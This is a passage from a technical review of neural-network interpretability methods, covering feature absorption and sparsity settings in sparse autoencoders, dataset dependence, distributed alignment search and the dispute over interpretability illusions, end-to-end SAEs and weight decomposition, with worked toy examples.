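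An SAE with two latents can rebuild both activations exactly with either of two dictionaries. The first has the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which match the features. The second replaces the child's vector with (0.71, 0.71), the sum of the parent and child directions scaled to length 1.

| Activation | Latent values with (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Latent values with (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
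| (1, 0), another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 1), "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

The wrong dictionary has a lower loss because of "short", for the same reason that a merged latent gave a lower loss for two properties that always occur together. The parent latent still has the right decoder vector, but it no longer fires on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the child's latent has absorbed the parent's direction.

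The encoder can produce this pattern. The encoder vector (1, −1) gives the parent latent a pre-activation of 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). The encoder vector (0, 1.41) gives the other latent 0 and 1.41 for the same inputs.

Training can also get there gradually. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent latent has the encoder vector $(1, -\delta)$, and the other latent's decoder vector is $(\delta, 1)$ scaled to length 1. With a suitable encoder for the second latent, the reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$, and the latents' values on "short" add up to

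$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}.$$

This total falls steadily, from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. An SAE that starts with the correct dictionary can therefore lower its loss by moving away from that dictionary. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the decoder vectors.

They also trained an SAE with four latents on synthetic data with exactly four features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, while the latents for the other two features stayed correct. Absorption also occurred when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then had a value of 1.00 when the parent appeared alone and 0.67 when both were present.

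### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word, a convenient task because the correct answer is known for every word. They compared latents from published Gemma Scope SAEs of two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with linear probes trained to detect each letter.

In one SAE at layer 3, a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases on which it fires. This latent didn't fire on "short", although a probe classified the word correctly and the model could name its first letter. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead.

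The decoder vector of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the component along the probe's direction from its decoder vector, ablating the latent had no significant effect, so the information about the letter S was in that component.

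To count such cases automatically, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's usual latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if another latent had some similarity to the probe's direction and a clearly larger ablation effect than every other latent. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common with larger dictionaries and lower L0.

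This count probably misses many cases, because it ignores words where several latents share the absorbed direction and words where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another position. The experiments concern only spelling, so we can't infer how often absorption affects other kinds of features.

Absorption doesn't show up in the examples on which a latent fires most strongly, because it affects cases where the latent should fire but doesn't. An auditor who relies on a single latent to detect biased or deceptive behaviour could therefore miss particular forms of it. Finding these gaps requires checking whether the latent fires on labelled examples of the concept, including its specific forms.

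### An L0 that is too low or too high

Absorption becomes more common as L0 falls, and a low L0 can also cause an SAE to mix two features when neither is a parent of the other. For example, one of ten activations might contain only a feature along (1, 0), another only a feature along (0, 1), a third both, and the other seven neither. The two features then occur together more often than they would by chance. An SAE that can use two latents at once can reconstruct all ten activations exactly with the dictionary (1, 0) and (0, 1).

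If the SAE can use only one latent per activation, the same dictionary leaves a squared error of 1 on the activation (1, 1). Replacing the second decoder vector with (0.53, 0.85) reduces the total error to 0.38. The new vector is 32 degrees away from the second feature's direction and mixes in part of the first. The error rises on the activation with only the second feature, but falls by more on the activation with both.

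Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show the same effect during training. They generated data from 50 orthogonal features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features correctly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. Someone comparing SAEs by their reconstruction at a given sparsity, as many papers do, would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary.

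The mixing follows the correlations between features. In a smaller experiment, each latent picked up a positive component of a feature that tended to occur with its own and a negative component of one that tended not to. The SAE had started from the correct dictionary, and lowering its L0 from 2 to 1.8 was enough to cause the mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so longer training or a better starting point can't solve the problem.

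An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 recovered the features, while those that started at 2 never fully did. This is a reason to increase the sparsity penalty gradually during training, so that L0 approaches its target from above.

In a real network, nobody knows how many features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder vectors,

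$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder vectors overlap more and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. On the synthetic data, it was lowest at the true L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes on a few latents also performed best near 200. The evidence for an exact optimum is weak, because one of the Gemma curves was almost flat over a wide range. They therefore recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. By this standard, many published SAEs are too sparse, including the Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope SAEs, which have L0 values between 10 and 150.

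I would hesitate to call 200 the correct L0 for Gemma-2-2B, though.

In the first-letter experiments on the same model, single latents performed best with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the early layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Those experiments used other SAEs and a narrower task, but they show that the best L0 depends on what one measures. Different latents may also need different thresholds. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents in one SAE were firing too often and others too rarely. A higher L0 also has a drawback, since TopK SAEs with a larger $k$ tend to be less consistent between seeds.

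### The same network, different text

The training text determines how often each feature occurs, and therefore how much including it reduces the SAE's average error. If nothing else in the dictionary covers a feature of strength $s$ that occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, leaving it out adds about $p s^2$ to the average squared error. Suppose a medical concept occurs once per 100,000 tokens of web text and once per 1,000 tokens of medical text. Leaving it out then adds 100 times as much error on the medical text, although the network represents the concept in the same way in both.

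This helps explain why the medical SAEs trained by O'Neill and colleagues explained more variance than general-purpose ones of the same size. Their latents included specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and sensations of taste. The training set was fairly small, about 50 million tokens. The improvement shows that a specialised SAE makes better use of a limited dictionary in its own field, but not that its latents are closer to the network's own units.

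An SAE trained on general web text can miss directions that matter in a chat model. Arditi and colleagues had found a direction related to whether a chat model refuses a request. In the forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat from a few SAE latents. An SAE trained on web text did not give a sparse, interpretable reconstruction, and its most relevant latent steered refusals less well than the original direction. An SAE trained on chat data did better at both.

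The language model was the same in both cases, so the web-text SAE's failure didn't mean the model lacked the direction. The SAE had either missed the relevant concepts or scattered them across many latents. The post presents these as preliminary results on one small model. A commenter guesses that very narrow training data could cause excessive splitting, because an SAE with spare latents would use them for unusual combinations of features.

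Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, tried to avoid outside text by having each language model generate the text used to train its SAEs, starting from only a beginning-of-text marker. They expected this to prevent latents that reflect unfamiliar data rather than the model. They then trained two SAEs with different seeds on each dataset and counted the decoder vectors that matched between the two with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

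Training SAEs on the model's own text gave mixed results. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents recurred, compared with 13% to 22% for three datasets of instructions and answers. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text gave about the same overlap as two of the three. Ordinary web text usually did at least as well as the model's own text. In four of five other models, both web datasets gave more overlap, and in GPT-2 one of them did. Each setting was tested with only one pair of seeds, so the small differences are weak evidence.

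One likely reason is that the generated text was less varied. Only 0.4% of the tokens in Gemma 2B's vocabulary appeared at the start of its generated texts. But the SAEs trained on generated text scored best in 12 of 18 probing comparisons.

Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", meaning latents that fire on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. SAEs trained on the models' own text had fewer of these in five of seven models. Such latents aren't necessarily fake, though, since one could fire often on random tokens because it represents something general that the network uses.

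### Settings to report

A statement such as "the model has a latent for refusal" is hard to judge without the settings that produced the latent. Cho and colleagues report the basic settings well, listing the layer, dictionary size, $k$, learning rate, seeds and text passage length for each of their 27 combinations of model and dataset. They also state the number of training tokens. Other findings need a few more details.

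| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact network, layer and place within the layer | Directions and reconstruction scores differ between them |
| Type of SAE, dictionary size and number of live latents | These affect splitting, gaps and combinations |
| Target L0 and the L0 measured on the test text | A low L0 encourages absorption and mixing |
| Training text, number of tokens and passage length | The text determines which features are worth including |
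| Seeds, number of runs and the rule for matching latents | Overlap can't be interpreted without them |
| How the latent was chosen and where it fails to fire | A good label can hide exceptions |

An SAE's size and training text matter most when a researcher reports that a latent is absent. Kissane and colleagues' experiment shows that failing to find a refusal latent in an SAE trained on web text is weak evidence about a chat model. Searching a larger SAE and one trained on relevant text would make the negative result stronger.

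Researchers who try several autoencoder sizes, as Leask and colleagues recommend, should also report how many they tried and test the chosen autoencoder on new data. The best of ten autoencoders can look good by chance, and readers can't account for that if they see only its settings.

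## Does training a module on the network's outputs make it faithful?

Ordinary probes and SAEs are trained without using the later layers, so one remedy is to include the network's output in the training objective. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this for one direction or a small group of directions, and end-to-end SAEs do it for a whole dictionary. Both give better control of the output, but a network can sometimes produce the right output through a computation it doesn't normally use.

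### Finding a direction by swapping

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS. It works as follows:

1. Write down a simple algorithm for the task and pick one of its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer and rotate its activations, so that the new coordinates are values along directions instead of neurons.
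3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. In the base run, replace one or more rotated coordinates with their values from the source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base input if the variable had its value from the source.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with many pairs. The network's weights don't change.

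The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and its two neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. The hypothesis is that it stores the first input as a separate variable. In this example, the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). The base activation is (−0.34, 0.94), which gives −1.20, or "false". With the first input taken from the source, the algorithm would compute "1 and 1", so the corresponding swap in the network should change its output to "true".

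Swapping the first neuron replaces −0.34 with 0.60. The output rises only to −0.26, and the answer is still "false". Along the direction (0.94, 0.34), the base activation has the value 0 and the source activation has the value 1. Swapping this coordinate adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base activation, which becomes (0.60, 1.28). The output rises to 0.08, and the answer changes to "true".

One swap doesn't determine the direction. The successful direction is 20 degrees from the first neuron's axis, but any angle between about 14 and 51 degrees would also have given "true". Testing all 16 combinations of base and source narrows the range to 14–23 degrees, and every direction in that range has perfect accuracy. DAS therefore needs varied base-source pairs, and even a perfect score can leave the direction partly undetermined.

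### What a perfect score can hide

Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. DAS found directions for these two variables with 100% accuracy, measured on the training swaps. A search through groups of neurons reached only 60%, where guessing would get about 50%. A single neuron or group of neurons can therefore fail the test even when the network computes the variable.

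Even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network stores the variable as a unit. In another experiment, a fine-tuned version of BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace (a set of directions) that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Swapping the subspace's values between inputs gave 100% accuracy. But a further rotation split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the subspace contained the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the matching-pairs network found no such split.

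They also ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance. DAS couldn't raise accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A large enough random network contains many accidental effects on the output, and an optimiser can find a useful combination of them.

The researcher also has to supply the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" and notes that the space of possible algorithms is vast. In the original method, the researcher must choose the size of the subspace too, but Boundless DAS, a version introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size during training.

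A direction that DAS finds can be a poor detector. On Llama-2-7B, where the best ridge probe came close to the DAS direction, Emneby and colleagues fitted a linear readout of the year of birth to each direction. The DAS readout left 69% of the variance unexplained and the ridge readout left 25%, even though the DAS direction steered slightly better.

### A direction that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. They start with a network that copies a number $x$ through three neurons:

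$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Now swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two neurons and leaves out the third. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their values along the direction are 0.71 and 3.54. The swap adds the difference, 2.83, times the direction:

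$$(1, 0, 1) + 2.83 \cdot (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had transferred $x$. The first neuron supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second turns it into an effect on the output. Swapping either neuron alone would not change the output, because the first has no effect on it and the second has the same value in both runs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

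MLPs in real transformers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the rest of the network. If a property affects the neurons at all, it will probably show up in some of these dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the Mary-and-John task described earlier. GPT-2 Small uses the order of the two names to find the one that isn't repeated, and earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP at layer 8. They used DAS to find one direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They then swapped activations between prompts with opposite name orders, which should make the network answer "John" instead of "Mary".

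Without a swap, GPT-2 gives the correct name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, a difference of 3.5 in log-odds. The table shows the average share of this log-odds difference that each swap removed. A value above 100% means that, on average, the swap made the wrong name more probable than the correct one.

| Part swapped | Lead removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
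| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that can't influence the output, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the network answer correctly. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so Makelov and colleagues counted a part as disconnected if the three attention heads that copy the correct name couldn't read it. This direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those heads' choice of name was most sensitive to. At the last position, every signal from earlier layers must pass through the residual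 stream, so a swap there is less likely to create a route that bypasses the normal one.

They could even find an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, but its neurons still vary with name order because their inputs do, and an optimiser can exploit this variation.

They report the same pattern for facts in GPT2-XL. DAS found MLP directions that could change a recalled fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They also showed that a popular way of editing facts, which makes a small change to an MLP's output weights, is roughly equivalent to intervening along one direction. This may explain why such edits can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

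### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and other researchers behind DAS rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see these effects as facts about distributed representations that a good method should discover. Activations usually vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too.

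They support this with the three-neuron network, where everyone agrees that the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), is a faithful direction. Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 · (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and the remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swap along the remaining part alone, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test for illusions would reject this faithful direction.

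This calculation leaves the remaining vector at length 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a unit vector. Scaled to length 1, the remaining vector is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the swap produces the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger, but in this network it removes the loss. Even so, the test doesn't separate the two directions. The supposedly illusory direction leaves the same vector after rescaling, so the test accepts both. They leave the same vector because the network has only one output number, so there is only one direction that the output weights don't ignore.

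Another reason the example can't settle the dispute, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, is that rotating the hidden layer gives an equivalent network in which the "illusory" direction has the third neuron's role. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

The objections to the language-model experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% accuracy as a failure to find any relevant structure, because they routinely reach much higher values, such as about 85% on a reasoning task with the Alpaca model. They also point out that the share of the lead removed can be misleading: if the network gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, half of the lead is gone but the answer is the same. The lead is typically larger here, though. Removing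 46.7% of a lead of 3.5 lowers the odds from 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several such changes together could reverse the answer.

Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the experiment on facts was fitted to a single pair of facts. The implied algorithm was "return the source's answer", and a direction fitted to one pair probably won't work on others. This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a typical use of DAS. The objection applies less to the experiment on names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

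Both groups agree on where GPT-2 represents name order. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of this information. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that needs a disconnected part to work. The distinction may not matter for controlling the output, but it matters for explaining how the network handles ordinary inputs, because the swap creates a combination of values that those inputs don't produce. Requiring high accuracy on new examples would have ruled out the MLP direction here, but it doesn't rule out the problem in general.

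### Maps that can run the algorithm themselves

DAS uses a rotation, so the variables it finds are always linear subspaces. Some features may not have that form, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. These assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation exists for every output.

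Roughly, the result holds because a map without restrictions can act like a lookup table. It determines the input from the activation and looks up the value that the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, it returns an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the Mary-and-John task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. With non-linear maps, they also got over 80% on the matching-pairs task in random networks, and the differences Geiger and colleagues had found between layers disappeared.

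The proof depends on the flexibility of the map, so the results don't make linear DAS meaningless. But they make an accuracy score hard to interpret without knowing how flexible the map was and what accuracy the same map achieves on a random network. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. The complexity a map needs may therefore be more informative about the network than the accuracy is. But they see no principled way to trade off complexity against accuracy, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

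### SAEs trained on the output

An end-to-end SAE needs no hypothesis about the algorithm. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, feed the SAE's reconstruction through the rest of the network during training and minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

Here $y$ is the network's normal prediction and $\hat{y}$ is its prediction after the splice. The KL divergence between them replaces the usual reconstruction error, and the second term is an L1 penalty on the latents. The network's weights stay fixed.

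When a module is trained on the network's outputs, leaving out a strong property that the network doesn't use won't raise the loss, but leaving out a weak one that it does use will. For example, Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 Small that had little effect on the output. An ordinary SAE represented it faithfully, but an SAE trained on the output didn't.

They also trained a third kind of SAE, which adds a penalty for changing the activations of later layers:

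$$\frac{\beta}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2.$$

The SAE is at layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers, and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ after the splice. The penalty doesn't cover layer $l$ itself, so the SAE can still leave out properties that have no later effect. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that raise the next-token loss by similar amounts. Each started with 46,080 latents.

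| Training objective | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, between 50 and 300, both kinds of end-to-end SAE increased the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAEs more data or larger dictionaries didn't noticeably narrow the difference in loss. The third kind's automatic label scores were no worse than those of ordinary SAEs.

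The gain in output faithfulness is large, but the SAE trained only on the output made activations in later layers much less like the originals. It evidently reached a similar output through different intermediate steps. Its latents also varied greatly between seeds, whereas those of the other two kinds were fairly reproducible. Braun and colleagues suggest that many different sets of latents can produce the same output through different steps.

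The three-neuron network shows why training might favour such a route. Let $x = 4$, so the activation is (4, 0, 4) and the output is 4. A latent that writes along the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), needs a value of 4 to produce this output. One that writes along the dormant second neuron needs a value of only 2, because that neuron has twice the effect on the output. One that writes along (0, 0.89, 0.45) needs only 1.79. All three give the same output for every positive $x$, so the L1 penalty favours the last, which writes mostly to a neuron that is always zero in the original network.

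The penalty on later activations discourages long detours, because the network has to return to its normal activations at each later layer. It can't detect a detour that begins and ends within one layer, as in this example. It also can't separate two properties that always occur together.

These experiments used GPT-2 Small and a model with a million parameters. Gemma Scope 2 has since applied the idea to larger models by giving a few of its SAEs extra training.

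### Comparing directions, latents and neurons

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and others published in 2025, compares these tools. One of its two tracks gives each method a known variable in an algorithm and measures how well swapping the units the method selects reproduces the algorithm's answers. DAS did best, and SAE latents did no better than plain neurons.

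This ranking fits the evidence on steering, where labelled examples also gave better control than labelled latents. But it partly reflects the design of the test, because DAS trains on swaps and the benchmark scores swaps. The SAEs were trained to represent everything in the activations, with no information about which variable the test would use. The tie between latents and neurons is more informative, since neither was trained for the task. It suggests that SAE latents offer little benefit over neurons for changing a known variable.

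### Decomposing the weights

DAS and end-to-end SAEs use the network's later computation to choose directions, but they still describe activations, which may not determine the network's units. Weight decomposition starts from the network's parameters instead. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes the weights as a sum of components. The method trains the components to add up to the original weights and to be simple, with only a few used on any one input.

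Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged. Its weight matrix is the identity, and one can split it in many ways, including

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If only one of the two numbers is ever non-zero at a time, the first split needs one component per input and the second needs both, so the method selects the first. If the inputs lay along (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.8, 0.6) instead, it would select the second. The result therefore still depends on the data. But the components have to add up to the network's actual weights, so the method, unlike a flexible alignment map, can't introduce a computation that the weights don't contain.

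The first experiments used toy networks, including one that stores features in superposition, and recovered their known mechanisms. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which was less sensitive to its settings and worked on somewhat larger toy networks. Researchers can test structural faithfulness directly on these networks because they already know the mechanisms. But the networks are far smaller than the language models that researchers study with probes and SAEs, so success on them is only weak evidence that the approach will work at that scale.
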